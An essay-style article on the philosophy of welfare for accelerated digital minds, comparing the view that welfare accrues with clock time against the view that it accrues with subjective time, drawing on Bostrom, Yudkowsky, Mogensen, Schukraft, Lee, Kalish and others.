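# Subjective speed and welfare per unit time for accelerated minds

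## Fast minds and two ways of timing a life

The subjective speed of a mind is the rate at which its mental life runs compared with an ordinary human's. This rate hardly varies among people, so nobody has had to decide whether an hour of happiness means an hour on the clock or an hour as someone lives through it. For a mind running on a computer, the two could differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Philosophers who write about welfare (how well or badly a life goes for the one living it) disagree about which length would then count. The same question comes up for small animals with fast metabolisms, which may live through more in a day than people do, but the difference could be much larger for computers.

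Suppose a computer runs a software copy of a human brain a thousand times faster than the original brain ran. For one hour of clock time, the copy feels a steady, mild pleasure, about as strong as that of sitting in the sun. In that hour it goes through a thousand hours of mental life, or about 42 days. A human feels an equally mild pleasure for the same hour. The copy may have gained as much as the human did, as much as the human would gain from 42 days of the same pleasure, or some amount that neither clock time nor subjective time measures. The same possibilities apply to harm if both feel a dull toothache instead.

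### Emulations, and why they might run fast

Such a copy is usually called an emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) follow a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in separating emulations from simulations. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces them by running through the same internal causes and effects, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It would write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for welfare because the best reason to think a copy feels what the original felt is that it goes through the same steps.

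The speed factor, written *s*, is the number of times faster a mind runs than an ordinary human brain. People have *s* = 1, and the copy in the sun has *s* = 1000. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that computer clocks tick billions of times a second, millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and that electronic signals can also travel faster than nerve impulses. It concludes that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware, though more speed requires more hardware.

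But clock rates are only a loose guide to speed of thought. A processor spends many cycles on what a single neuron does in a millisecond, and it has to simulate a great many neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the simplest spiking model of a neuron at 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, excluding the synapses, which often require most of the computation. For a whole human brain in real time, they repeat the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, which is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. Running at *s* = 1000 multiplies the requirement by a thousand. The supercomputer El Capitan, at about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second, could in theory reach *s* = 1000 if the low end of the range is right, but at the high end it would need some 18,000 years to simulate one second of mental life.

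No human emulation exists at any speed. The closest in size is a heavily simplified model of 86 billion neurons by Lu and colleagues. Zanichelli and colleagues list it as running 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so its *s* is around 0.01. They attribute the difficulty at mammalian scale mainly to memory and the links between chips, and less to raw processing power.

Some artificial neural networks already run at least 1,000 times faster than biological ones, but they are far too small to emulate a human mind. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes a chip with 512 analog neuron circuits that run 1,000 times faster than biological neurons. A whole silicon wafer from the same family holds nearly 200,000 neurons and runs 10,000 times faster than biology, according to *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System*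 (2026). But a standard model of a patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons, set a record at only 22.7 times real time in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026). The philosophical question, however, requires only that a fast emulation be possible in principle.

The ordinary world would seem very slow to a fast mind watching it through a camera. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which a mind at *s* = 10,000 watches a friend's dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours. That is somewhat too long, because a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from table height, which would seem like just over an hour at that speed and about six and a half minutes at *s* = 1000.

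### The two sums

Most discussion of the question starts from a simple sum. Take how well off the subject is at a moment, multiply by how long that lasts, and add up the results. Let *w* be the level of welfare at a moment and *t* be clock time. Then the total is

W(clock) = ∫ w dt.

Subjective time, written τ, is time as the mind lives through it. On the simplest reading τ = *s*·*t*, and using it in place of *t* gives

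W(subjective) = ∫ w dτ = ∫ w·s dt.

If mild pleasure has a level of 1, the copy's hour is worth 1 × 1 = 1 on the first sum and 1 × 1000 = 1000 on the second. On the clock-time view, the first sum is the right one, at least as far as the length of experiences goes. On the subjective-time view, the second is right. The principle of subjective rate of time is a formal statement of this view.

For every human so far, *s* has stayed close to 1, so the two sums have always come out the same. Ordinary convictions such as "a longer headache is worse" therefore fit both views equally, and choosing between them requires arguing from cases nobody has lived through.

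Choosing between clock time and subjective time changes how a mind's welfare compares with that of other minds, and it can change whether a life is good on balance if the mind's speed varies. For a single mind that never changes speed, the choice is nearly one of units, like miles or kilometres. Switching clocks multiplies everything in its life by the same number, so a life that is good on balance stays good on balance. But suppose the copy, after its pleasant hour at *s* = 1000, slows down to *s* = 1 and spends ten hours in discomfort exactly as mild as the pleasure was. The total is 1 − 10 = −9 in clock time, so the copy would have been better off without the whole episode, but 1000 − 10 = 990 in subjective time.

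Both sums depend on assumptions that some philosophers reject. One is that running a mind faster does not change how strong its feelings are. Another is that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare at each of its moments, a claim known as temporal additivity.

### What the clock measures

In a note to *Welfare and Felt Duration*, which argues against measuring pleasures and pains by how long they feel, Mogensen (2025) answers an objection to the clock-time view from special relativity. Observers in relative motion disagree about how much time separates two events, so there might seem to be no fact about how long a pain lasted, in which case its length could hardly determine how bad it was. Mogensen replies that the relevant quantity is proper time, the time an ideal clock would show if it travelled with the sufferer, and all observers agree on what that clock shows.

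The arithmetic is short. If a ship moves at a constant speed *v* while a time *T* passes on the ground, the clock on board advances by *T*√(1 − v²/c²), where *c* is the speed of light. At 87 per cent of the speed of light the square root is about a half. A toothache that takes up two hours by the ground's reckoning then takes up one hour on board, and the people on the ground, doing the same calculation, will agree that the sufferer's own clock advanced by one hour. "Clock time" always means this quantity here. (Physicists often write it τ, the letter that stands for subjective time in the sums above.)

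Relativity does not explain a fast emulation's speed either. Motion slows a ship's processor, passengers and clocks together, so it leaves *s* unchanged. For the copy in the sun, a clock on the same rack as the processor shows that one hour has passed, while the processor has run a thousand hours' worth of brain activity.

### Judging, feeling and running fast

People often misjudge how much time has passed, and these judgements are distinct from subjective time. Mogensen separates judged duration, which is how much time someone believes has passed, from felt duration, which is the conscious experience of time as passing at some rate. In his example, a person is in pain for six minutes but believes, before, during and ever after, that the pain lasts no more than five. She seems no better off for her mistake, because she had six minutes of pain. Likewise, if the copy looked at the wall clock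 and concluded that its pleasure had lasted an hour, or lost count and guessed a year, neither belief would by itself make the pleasure worth more or less.

Setting beliefs aside still leaves several different things that people might mean by time running fast or slow in a mind.

When a computer runs a whole emulation faster, its perception, thought, memory and mood all speed up by the same amount, the speed factor *s*. If the emulation lives in a virtual world that runs at the same pace, it has nothing to compare itself with and would notice no change.

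Thought can also speed up while perception does not. People in car crashes and falls often report that time slowed down. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that a few seconds seemed like five minutes. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips attribute such reports to a burst of fast thinking, which makes the outside world seem slow by comparison. A single number *s* would describe the episode badly, because nobody supposes that the student's entire brain was running at many times its normal rate.

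Mogensen also cites clinical and laboratory studies in which pain made time seem to drag, and others that link good moods with time seeming to pass quickly. Here too the brain presumably runs at about its usual speed, but the effect could still matter a good deal for welfare. Some philosophers, including Jamie Mayerfeld, hold that happiness cannot make up for intense suffering of the same strength and length. If felt duration is what counts, this view has a simple explanation other than a brute preference for avoiding pain. A minute of agony would feel longer than a minute of joy, so there would be more suffering to make up for.

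A copy running at a steady *s* = 1000 is unlike a person in the car crash or the dragging minute, because it has no sense of time being stretched. Mogensen observes that a mind perceiving the world in the way that is normal for it will find time passing neither quickly nor slowly, whether it belongs to a hummingbird, a human being or an emulation on fast hardware. So although the copy gets through a thousand hours' worth of processing in an hour, it doesn't follow that the hour *feels* a thousand hours long. To give some content to the claim that it does, Mogensen suggests finding the features of a mind whose changes make time feel slow or fast within one person, then asking whether their normal values differ between kinds of mind. Much of the dispute is about what those features are and whether they matter.

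### Welfare and the assumption of consciousness

How much this matters depends partly on what welfare is. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, and desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think certain things, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better however the person feels about them. The copy's mild pleasure is a convenient test because hedonists count it outright, most people want such feelings, and objective lists often include pleasure. Mogensen assumes no particular theory of welfare. He allows that length may matter for other goods too, such as a desire held for many years, but he thinks felt length seems especially likely to matter for pleasures and pains, since it is natural to think they are good or bad because of how they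 feel.

All of this assumes that an emulation could feel anything, which no test settles. Many philosophers think it could, because they take consciousness to depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Others think consciousness needs living tissue, or some physical property of brains that a computer running the right program would lack. Shulman and Bostrom assume the first position in a footnote, and Mogensen grants it only for the sake of argument.

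If the sceptics are right, the copy's hour contains no pleasure, however fast the copy runs. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that a digital mind could have preferences whether or not it is conscious, since preferences can be understood as part of what explains a system's goal-directed behaviour. A desire theorist who does not require that satisfied desires be felt would still have to decide whether a fast mind that gets what it wants for an hour has had it for one hour or for a thousand.

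## The view that welfare accrues with subjective time

The best-known statement of the subjective-time view is in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011). They imagine an upload (their word for an emulation) that runs at *s* = 1000 and finishes the morning newspaper and a few emails while it watches a dropped coffee mug fall. It experiences about 17 minutes for each second in the room. They then ask whether a fast mind's pain is more urgent than a human's when both are in pain. At the upload's speed, each second of delay would add about 17 minutes of pain for the fast mind and one second for the human.

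Ordinary moral rules don't settle whether an experience's objective or subjective duration matters, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a new one, the principle of subjective rate of time. Under this principle, when the length of an experience has basic normative significance, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts".

The word "basic" limits the principle to cases where length matters in itself and not for what it leads to. For example, the principle has no bearing on the hour a human colleague spends waiting because of the upload's toothache. The principle also doesn't imply that length always matters. Someone who thought a long happy life no better than a short one could accept it and never need to apply it.

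Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that racing thoughts do not amount to a faster rate of subjective time. They doubt that even cocaine speeds up the brain's basic computations much. They think the drugged brain probably switches between more thoughts and spends less subjective time on each, so the total stays about the same. The principle therefore concerns how fast a whole mind runs.

They say they are formulating this principle, not arguing for it, but Shulman and Bostrom still cite the chapter when they apply the idea to longer lives. Shulman and Bostrom write that if a digital mind lives through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, subjective time seems the correct measure of how much well-being it gains from extended life. On that measure, a rich digital mind can buy more life by running faster, while a rich human mostly cannot buy more life. Doubling the mind's speed takes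 roughly twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology, so at first each extra dollar buys about as much additional life as the one before. Because the gain goes to a mind that already exists, it should count even for people who care about making existing individuals better off but see no value in creating new ones.

None of this gives a reason to believe the principle. The literature contains three arguments for it, two of which are stated most clearly by philosophers who reject it.

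### The subject's own standpoint

Mogensen explains the appeal of subjective duration before he argues against it. His explanation can be set out in three steps.

1. The right standpoint for judging how well a life goes for someone is her own.
2. From her own standpoint, an experience lasts as long as the time she lives through while having it.
3. So if two experiences match in intensity, clock time and everything else that matters, the one that is subjectively longer makes a bigger difference to her welfare.

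For the first step he cites Peter Railton and Connie Rosati, who hold, roughly, that nothing can be good for a person if it could never matter to her. The copy in the sun shows how the rest is meant to work. If its virtual world runs at the same pace as its mind, the calendar on its wall has advanced by 42 days. The clock in the server room has advanced by one hour, but the copy may never find that out, and its experiences would be the same if the clock had advanced by a year.

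But a person's standpoint includes her beliefs, and her beliefs about how long a pain lasted don't change how bad it was. Defenders therefore have to say which part of her standpoint fixes the length of an experience, and why that part counts when her beliefs do not. They can reply that the copy really did have 42 days' worth of perceptions and thoughts, so the 42 days are not just a belief. This seems right, but a clock-time theorist can accept that the copy had that much mental life and still deny that the amount of pleasure depends on it, so the first premise does not settle the matter by itself.

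### Intensity and duration

Another argument starts from how people already measure the strength of a pain. Schukraft (2020), in *The Subjective Experience of Time*, wanted to compare the welfare of different species, some of which may have faster experiences than humans do. He describes two subjects who receive the same electric shock, and the one it hurts more has the worse pain even though the current was the same. He thinks the length of a pain should likewise be measured by how long it feels rather than by the clock.

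1. What matters about the strength of a pain is how strong it feels, and not the physical strength of whatever caused it.
2. There is no good reason to treat length differently from strength.
3. So what matters about the length of a pain is how long it feels.

Schukraft concludes that the quality of an experience is its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration. He measures felt duration by the number of subjective moments in a given stretch of clock time. Felt duration can't be a sense of slowness, because the copy in the sun does not feel its hour drag. A higher rate of subjective moments then multiplies every good or bad feeling a subject actually has. He contrasts this with a wide emotional range, which adds nothing to the life of someone who only feels mild moods.

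Mogensen answers the argument in a forum post, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* (2024). He agrees that the intensity of a burning pain matters, rather than the heat of the stove. Similarly, it matters how long the pain lasts afterwards, rather than how long the hand was on the stove, but a clock can measure the pain's length. Schukraft's conclusion requires a further distinction between how long the pain lasts and how long it seems to last. The counterpart for intensity would be a distinction between how intense a sensation is and how intense it seems, and Mogensen doubts that this makes sense.

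I think the reply succeeds against the argument as Schukraft states it. Treating length like strength shows that we should measure the sensation, not its cause. Both sides already accept this, and it leaves open which clock to use for the sensation.

Schukraft's way of identifying real differences in subjective time also has a problem. Some days seem to pass faster than others, but he calls these differences illusory because people don't appear to move in slow motion on a dull afternoon. He also suggests telling real differences from illusory ones by asking whether they are morally relevant. Using that test assumes the conclusion, since a difference would count as real only if it already mattered morally. His other criterion, the number of subjective moments, avoids this circularity but needs an account of what a subjective moment is.

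### An hour of pain at double speed

Lee (2013) begins *Subjective Duration* with a choice between one hour and two hours of constant pain at the same intensity. The one-hour session is better, mainly because it contains less pain. The obvious way to measure the amount of pain is to sum it over clock time, as some economists and psychologists do.

Lee then changes the case so that both sessions last one hour by the clock and the pain is equally intense at every moment of both. But just before one of them, all the neural processing in the person's brain doubles in speed.

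1. For the person going through it, the fast hour will be exactly like two ordinary hours of the same pain.
2. If she is choosing only by what the sessions will be like for her, she should choose as she would between two ordinary hours and one.
3. Between those, it is reasonable to choose one hour.
4. So she should choose the session at ordinary speed. Clock time is the same in both, so it cannot be what makes that session better.

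This is the most persuasive of the three arguments because it doesn't require comparing different kinds of mind. One person is choosing for herself, at *s* = 2. Lee adds that the verdict would be the same if the subjectively shorter pain lasted considerably longer by the clock, although the person might then have a separate reason to avoid it, since it would take up more of her day.

Some psychological findings seem to count against step 3. People's ratings of a past pain depend mostly on its worst moment and its end, and very little on its length. They will even prefer a longer pain if the added part is milder. Lee replies that most people, on reflection, would agree that adding something bad to the end of an option cannot improve it. He also cites an experiment on choices made in advance, in which the value people put on painful experiences rose in proportion to their length.

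The argument's weak point is its first step. Lee writes that the fast hour will be "(in some sense)" exactly like two ordinary hours, and the dispute is over what that sense is. A clock-time theorist can accept that she will have twice as many thoughts during the fast hour, and will guess afterwards that two hours have passed, without accepting that she suffered twice as much.

Lee himself comes to doubt that the common-sense choice has any basis. He argues that experiences have no built-in felt length, and that the two pains may be exactly alike from moment to moment. He considers it a drawback of his own theory that it leaves this preference without support. His concession is good evidence that the preference is strong, since his theory would be easier to accept if people did not have it.

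### What there is more of

If a fast mind has more pain in an hour, it must have more of something, and an early suggestion was steps of computation. In the forum thread *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) argued that if producing some happiness takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally however quickly a computer runs them. Many people find the same thought compelling when they imagine one simulated life run at several speeds.

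The most developed account of subjective time is *The Subject in Subjective Time* (Kalish 2024), a master's thesis in bioethics that Devin Kalish posted online. Kalish complains that most writers simply assert that subjective time matters, and that even Schukraft never defines it. Kalish defines it as the rate at which a certain part of the mind's processing runs compared with the stream of events reaching it from outside.

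Kalish first argues that experience must keep pace with processing. Suppose every process in a woman's brain slows to half speed while a friend is talking to her. If her experience continued at the old rate, she would hear the end of the conversation before her brain had processed it, which is absurd. For the same reason, Kalish rejects the idea that subjective time depends on the number of "frames" of experience per second. More frames without more processing would make her experience of the conversation sharper, but not subjectively longer.

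The case for caring about this quantity is based on an arcade game in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a player lives out another person's whole life in a few minutes. Kalish compares three games that take equally long by the arcade's clock. In the first, the player's brain runs so fast that she lives through decades. The second is an ordinary game. In the third, the machine gives her false memories of decades she never lived. If her average level of feeling is the same in each, summing her welfare over clock time gives all three games the same value. Yet the first game seems to matter far more than the other two, and Kalish thinks no one who woke up in such an arcade would accept that her life so far had counted for only a few minutes.

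Kalish also sees why this is hard to defend. The clock-time theorist will agree about how good each instant of the fast life was, and disagree only about how much it adds to the total. A player's later sense of having lived for decades cannot settle that disagreement, because the player with false memories has the same sense.

Kalish's way out is to change what the sum adds over. One way of thinking about welfare treats it as a quantity in the universe, with minds as the containers that hold it. On another, which Kalish prefers, morality starts with the individuals who matter, and welfare is good because it is good for them. On this second approach, the question is how much welfare happens to how much of a subject. If *E*(*t*) is the level of welfare at clock time *t*, and *T* measures how far the subject's stream of processing has advanced, then

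∫ *E*(*t*) d*t* becomes ∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*.

Here *T*′ is the rate at which the stream advances per unit of clock time. For an emulation running at a constant speed, *T*′ equals *s*, and the formula gives the subjective sum. The formula also covers changes of speed. If the copy spent half of its pleasant hour at *s* = 1000 and half at *s* = 1, with a welfare level of 1 throughout, the total would be 500 + 0.5 = 500.5.

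One difficulty is that the verbal definition and the formula can give different answers. In the arcade, the game world runs as fast as the player's brain, so her thoughts are no faster relative to the events she perceives than in ordinary life. Measured against those events, she has lived for a few minutes, which is the answer Kalish wanted to avoid. Subjective time has to be measured against something that did not speed up, such as the arcade's clock. The formula already does this, since it compares processing with *t*. It would be better to drop the reference to perceived events and define subjective time as processing per unit of clock time.

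It also matters which processing counts. Mogensen objects that a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts and memories move faster while she has it. Kalish replies that when people consider this case, they picture an ordinary racing mind. If someone sped up a person's thoughts one kind at a time, her mind would race at first, and at some point the world would start to look slow to her. Kalish thinks the thoughts that produce this change make up the subject, rather than being thoughts the subject merely has.

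Kalish reports Mogensen's response that people may have at least as much reason to identify with their feelings as with their thoughts. If the subject is her feelings, the speed of her thinking no longer matters. Kalish finds this worrying and answers with an analogy. A brain running at double speed processes the same amount of a hormone in half the time, and nobody would say it had processed only half as much. Perhaps amounts of experience should be measured the same way. But Kalish admits that the part of the mind that sets the rate of consciousness might not be the part that explains why time seems slow or fast, in which case the formula would track the wrong thing.

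*T* is easy to measure for an emulation, because the copy and the original go through the same steps. Other minds may have no shared steps by which to compare their subjective time. Mogensen compares the problem to deciding whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The subjective-time view is therefore much better defined for a sped-up human than for a bee or a machine designed from scratch.

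### Counting speed only once

Any view that multiplies welfare by speed has to avoid doing so twice. Some philosophers think that individuals differ in moral status, so that the same amount of suffering matters more in a being of higher status. Schukraft notes that on some of these views status depends partly on capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly a life can go, and he holds that a faster rate of experience increases that capacity. Together, these claims would make speed raise both the amount of welfare in the copy's hour and the weight given to that welfare. With a pleasure level of 1, the hour would be worth 1000 because the copy experiences it as a thousand hours. If status rose in proportion to speed, weighting would then raise the value to 1000 × 1000 = 1,000,000. Nothing about the copy justifies the second multiplication, since the first already counts all thousand hours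 of its mild pleasure.

Letting speed affect only duration avoids this double counting. If moral status depends on capacity for welfare at all, it should depend on how good or bad a mind can feel at a moment, which the speed factor does not change. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries, which get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, from super-patients, whose interests count for more because of their higher moral status. They list speed among the ways of becoming a super-beneficiary. A fast mind might also grow wiser over its subjective years, and on some theories this wisdom would raise its status. That would not be double counting, because a slow mind that became equally wise would gain the same status.

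Intensity can cause the same error. Someone might say that a fast mind feels more pain per clock second and record this as an intensity *s* times the original. That is legitimate as long as they then sum over clock time. Multiplying the raised intensity by subjective time would count *s* twice.

### What the view commits its holders to

Even when speed counts only once, the figures become very large. Bostrom and Yudkowsky calculate that a human mind sped up a million times would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. On this view, torturing such a mind for five minutes would count as about nine and a half years of torture. One clock second would count as more than 11 days, so preventing one second of torture for that mind would be better than preventing a week of equally intense torture for a human.

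Defenders of this view tend to think it is supported by cases like one that Kalish considers, a choice between one second of agony and half a second of the same agony stretched over a million subjective years, which would take a speed factor of about 60 trillion. Measured by clock time, the half second is half as bad. Kalish refuses to trade the full second for the half second and would give up strict adherence to a principle before doing so. Opponents can reply that the wording invites readers to imagine a million years of human agony, when the question is whether the half second contains that.

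Slow minds are a harder test for the view, because it makes their suffering count for less. Suppose an emulation runs at *s* = 0.001 and is in agony for a year. It experiences less than nine hours of subjective time, so on this view its year is slightly less bad than nine hours of equally intense agony in a human. Someone who could end the emulation's pain on any day of that year would have slightly less at stake over the whole year than a doctor who could spare one human patient nine hours of such agony.

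## The view that welfare accrues with clock time

On the clock-time view, the slowed emulation's year of agony counts as a full year. Mogensen has made the fullest case for this view, mostly by arguing against the alternative. He denies that, of two otherwise identical pains, the one that feels longer is worse.

His argument has three steps.

1. People have only a hazy idea of what felt duration is, so their conviction that it matters carries little weight until someone explains what it consists in.
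2. Philosophers have offered two attractive explanations. On one, time feels slow when a person's thoughts run fast compared with the events she perceives. On the other, it feels slow when her experience contains more separate frames.
3. Neither faster thoughts nor extra frames make a pain worse in themselves.

The first step has some support from psychology. John Wearden and colleagues, whom Mogensen cites, found that reports of time flying are often misleading. Someone who says an evening went quickly may only have looked at a clock and found it was later than she thought, without having felt that time was moving fast.

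The two explanations in the second step can both be true. Time might seem slow for one reason to a person in a car crash and for another to an animal whose eyes pick up more detail per second.

### Thoughts that outrun the world

Mogensen calls the explanation based on the speed of thought cognitivism. Phillips (2013) developed a version of it in *Perceiving the Passing of Time* to solve a puzzle about accidents. Suppose a rock climber falls for one second and experiences the fall as lasting ten. Phillips wants to defend the natural idea that an experience lasts as long as the event it seems to present. But then the climber's experience would have to continue for nine seconds after she hit the ground, even if the impact knocked her out.

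Phillips avoids this result by proposing that people perceive how long something lasts only relative to other things, including their own thinking, imagining and remembering. The climber thinks far more than people normally do in a second, so the fall seems long relative to her thinking, but her experience of it still lasts one second.

The proposal also explains why survivors tend to say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. A survivor will judge that the world was slow if she compares it with her usual pace of thought, and that her thoughts were fast if she compares them with the usual pace of the world. In the 1970s, Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti interviewed survivors of accidents. Among those who had believed they were about to die, 78 per cent reported a change in the passage of time and 68 per cent reported faster thoughts.

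Arstila (2012), in *Time slows down during accidents*, gives a similar account in which people notice their own speed indirectly, for example from how quickly they can shift attention or react. He adds that nobody can feel fast without a sense of what speed is normal, which he thinks adapts to circumstances. He mentions a patient with Parkinson's disease who moved very slowly but found these movements normal until a clock showed how long they took.

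The philosopher Simon Prosser instead ties felt duration to action. In his view, people perceive the world partly in terms of what they could do in it, and how fast time seems to pass depends on the range of actions they perceive as possible in a given interval. Mogensen thinks this view is close enough to cognitivism that the same objection applies.

Kalish tried to answer the objection that the speed of a person's thoughts seems irrelevant to how bad her pain is. Suppose two people have equally strong toothaches for ten seconds. One runs through a shopping list once, and the other runs through it five times. The second person has had more thoughts, but it is hard to see why her toothache was worse. Mogensen suspects that nobody would care about this difference unless a theory had persuaded them that felt duration consists in it.

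In real life, racing thoughts may well make pain worse, because they may lead a person to dread what comes next or fix her attention on the pain. Mogensen accepts this but counts it as a change in intensity, and his comparison holds intensity fixed. This is necessary because the extra badness of a more intense pain could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of its felt length. It also makes the comparison harder to imagine, because few people have had racing thoughts during a pain without any change in how much it hurt.

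The objection works only if the feeling of slow time consists in racing thoughts. If racing thoughts instead cause a separate feeling of slowness, as a smell can cause nausea, the feeling could matter even if the thoughts don't. Mogensen says that Giuliano Torrengo's work can be read this way, but he sets the possibility aside because he wants to explain felt duration in better-understood terms. A separate feeling of slowness would not help defenders of the subjective-time view much, however, because they want to count the hour of the copy in the sun as a thousand even though the copy has no such feeling.

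A more serious problem with the objection is that racing thoughts leave the processes behind a toothache running at about their usual speed, while a faster computer speeds up those processes too. Kalish gave a similar answer, and cognitivists cannot easily ignore the difference. Phillips discusses a planet, invented by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, on which everything happens twice as fast as on Earth. Phillips thinks a man on Earth and his counterpart there have exactly the same experience of duration, because the same amount of thinking accompanies each event in their lives.

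An emulation in an equally fast virtual world resembles the counterpart. Its toothache from breakfast to lunch feels as long as a human's, although it lasts a thousandth of the clock time. So if cognitivism is true, felt durations are what the subjective-time view requires, but whether they matter is still open. The shopping-list example doesn't settle that, because it speeds up the thoughts but leaves the toothache unchanged. Phillips, crediting Lee, also notes that his account needs more work to cover someone who speeds up gradually while awake.

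Cognitivism is too narrow to be a general theory of felt duration. It explains how time can feel slow even when perception does not sharpen. This fits the results of Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), who found in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* that people in free fall did not see in finer temporal detail. But because cognitivism does not tie felt duration to sharper perception, it cannot explain why a bird that sees a lamp flicker where a human sees steady light should live through more time than the human.

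### Counting frames

The other explanation supposes that experience comes in discrete units, like the frames of a film. In the nineteenth century, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer suggested that the pace of these units is a creature's basic measure of time. Merino-Rajme (2014) gives the clearest modern version in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration*. She calls the units quanta and holds that whatever appears within one quantum feels as if it takes one unit of subjective time.

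A quantum corresponds to what philosophers call the specious present, the short span of time that seems to be present all at once. Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a doorbell. People hear the "ding" before the "dong", but they hear both as a single whole, which they could not do with an entire concert.

Her theory explains why a good party seems to fly by although nobody at it seems to talk too fast. She thinks people form a rough impression of how many quanta have gone by, counting only the ones they notice. If each quantum lasted a second, a three-hour party would contain 10,800 of them. A guest who normally notices every quantum, but is so absorbed that he notices only 3,600, would feel that only an hour had passed. During a dull film, attention drifts from the screen, so people notice more quanta than usual and the film drags.

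If welfare depended on noticed quanta, the guest would gain only a third as much from the party as its clock time suggests, because she was enjoying it so much. Mogensen avoids this complication by dropping the requirement that quanta be noticed. Most people are unaware of any frames in their experience, but he thinks the theory can count them anyway. A person could still feel that time had slowed when her frame rate rose, because she would start to see details that usually blur together, such as the small turns an insect makes in flight.

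This version gives defenders of the subjective-time view a definite quantity, the number of frames. If human experience came in ten frames a second, an hour would contain 36,000 frames for a human and 36 million for the copy, assuming the copy's frames speed up with the rest of its brain.

It is less clear that a higher frame rate alone would make time feel slow. Arstila argues that if the senses delivered more snapshots per second but thought did not speed up to match, people would feel overwhelmed, as they do when an action film cuts too quickly. Time would then seem to go faster. An emulation would not have this problem, because its thinking speeds up too.

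Someone who accepts the frame theory might think it obvious that the amount of pain in an experience is the number of painful frames it contains, just as the size of a wall built from identical bricks depends on the number of bricks. Mogensen replies that conscious minds need not have frames. Even if human experience is discrete, nothing in the nature of consciousness seems to rule out a mind whose experience is continuous, and a method of measuring pain ought to work for that mind too.

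There are three things one might say about the number of frames in a minute of its pain:

- There is no such number. The pain then has no length on this measure, and nobody can compare it with a human's.
- There are uncountably many frames, one for each instant. But one second contains exactly as many instants as eight hours does, so the two pains would come out equally long.
- There is one frame for each unbroken stretch of consciousness. Eight hours of pain with unconsciousness on either side would then be no worse than one second of it, which is the absurdity Mogensen spells out.

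This argument does not require any continuous minds to exist. A defender of frame-counting could count frames only in discrete minds and use a clock for continuous ones. But she would then need an exchange rate between frames and seconds, and the frame count gives no reason to choose one rate over another.

A reader of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* raised another problem for the clock-time view by asking what happens if a mind's frames are instantaneous, with gaps between them. Their total clock time would be zero, so on this view such a mind could never suffer. The reader suggested counting the frames in this case. Mogensen conceded that the pain has to count for something, and tentatively attributed the difficulty to a wider oddity about things that have zero size without being nothing, such as events that have a probability of zero but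 can still happen.

Clock time does not work as a measure for every imaginable mind, because it fails for minds with instantaneous frames. But counting frames, the natural alternative, fails for continuous minds, and this failure is more damaging because it rules out even comparisons within a single mind.

### Finer detail in pain

Mogensen rejects the idea that frames matter simply as building blocks, so he considers two other reasons why having more of them could make a pain worse.

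A mind with more frames might feel the ups and downs of a pain that a slower mind would average out. Some philosophers, including Mayerfeld and Thomas Hurka, think that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, so that doubling the intensity more than doubles the badness. Suppose that badness is the square of intensity, and that a pain flickers evenly between intensities of 2 and 8. A mind with long frames feels a steady 5, which has a badness of 25. A mind with short frames feels both levels, and the average badness is (4 + 64)/2 = 34, so its pain is 36 per cent worse over the same clock time.

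This depends on a guess that a coarse-grained mind feels at most the average of the intensities a fine-grained mind would feel. Mogensen calls this guess pure conjecture. If a pain has constant intensity, the average is the same as the intensity at every moment, so extra frames make no difference to it.

More detail also stops helping once the frames are short enough to separate the 2s from the 8s. After that, a thousand times as many frames still gives 34. A whole emulation with a virtual body may gain nothing at all. When the computer runs it faster, the flicker in its pain speeds up as much as its frames do, so each frame covers the same part of the flicker as before. It would feel extra detail only in pains whose causes run at the pace of the outside world.

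### Gaps between frames

The other possible reason is that frames of pain might have unconscious gaps between them. If time feels slower when the frames are packed more closely together, then a pain that feels longer fills more of each second. The sufferer therefore spends more clock time in pain, which is surely worse.

People notice no such gaps, but Mogensen thinks this does not rule them out. An experience of a red, round patch need not itself be red or round. Similarly, an experience of an unbroken pain could consist of brief flashes, if each flash presents the state of the body over the moment just gone and these moments overlap.

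The existence of frames does not show that there are gaps between them either. A modern display holds each picture until the next one arrives, and consciousness might work the same way. Mogensen thinks the experimental evidence for frames supports sudden changes in experience, but not periods without any experience.

Even if there are gaps, closing them can do only so much. Suppose each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*. Pain fills *x* out of every *x* + *y* milliseconds, and the most it could ever fill is all of them. The largest possible increase is therefore

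(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

With 50-millisecond frames and 50-millisecond gaps, a ten-second pain contains five seconds of actual pain. Removing the gaps can raise this to at most ten seconds, however fast the mind runs. Removing them could make the pain a thousand times worse only if they were 999 times as long as the frames, which would mean almost 50 seconds of unconsciousness after each 50-millisecond frame.

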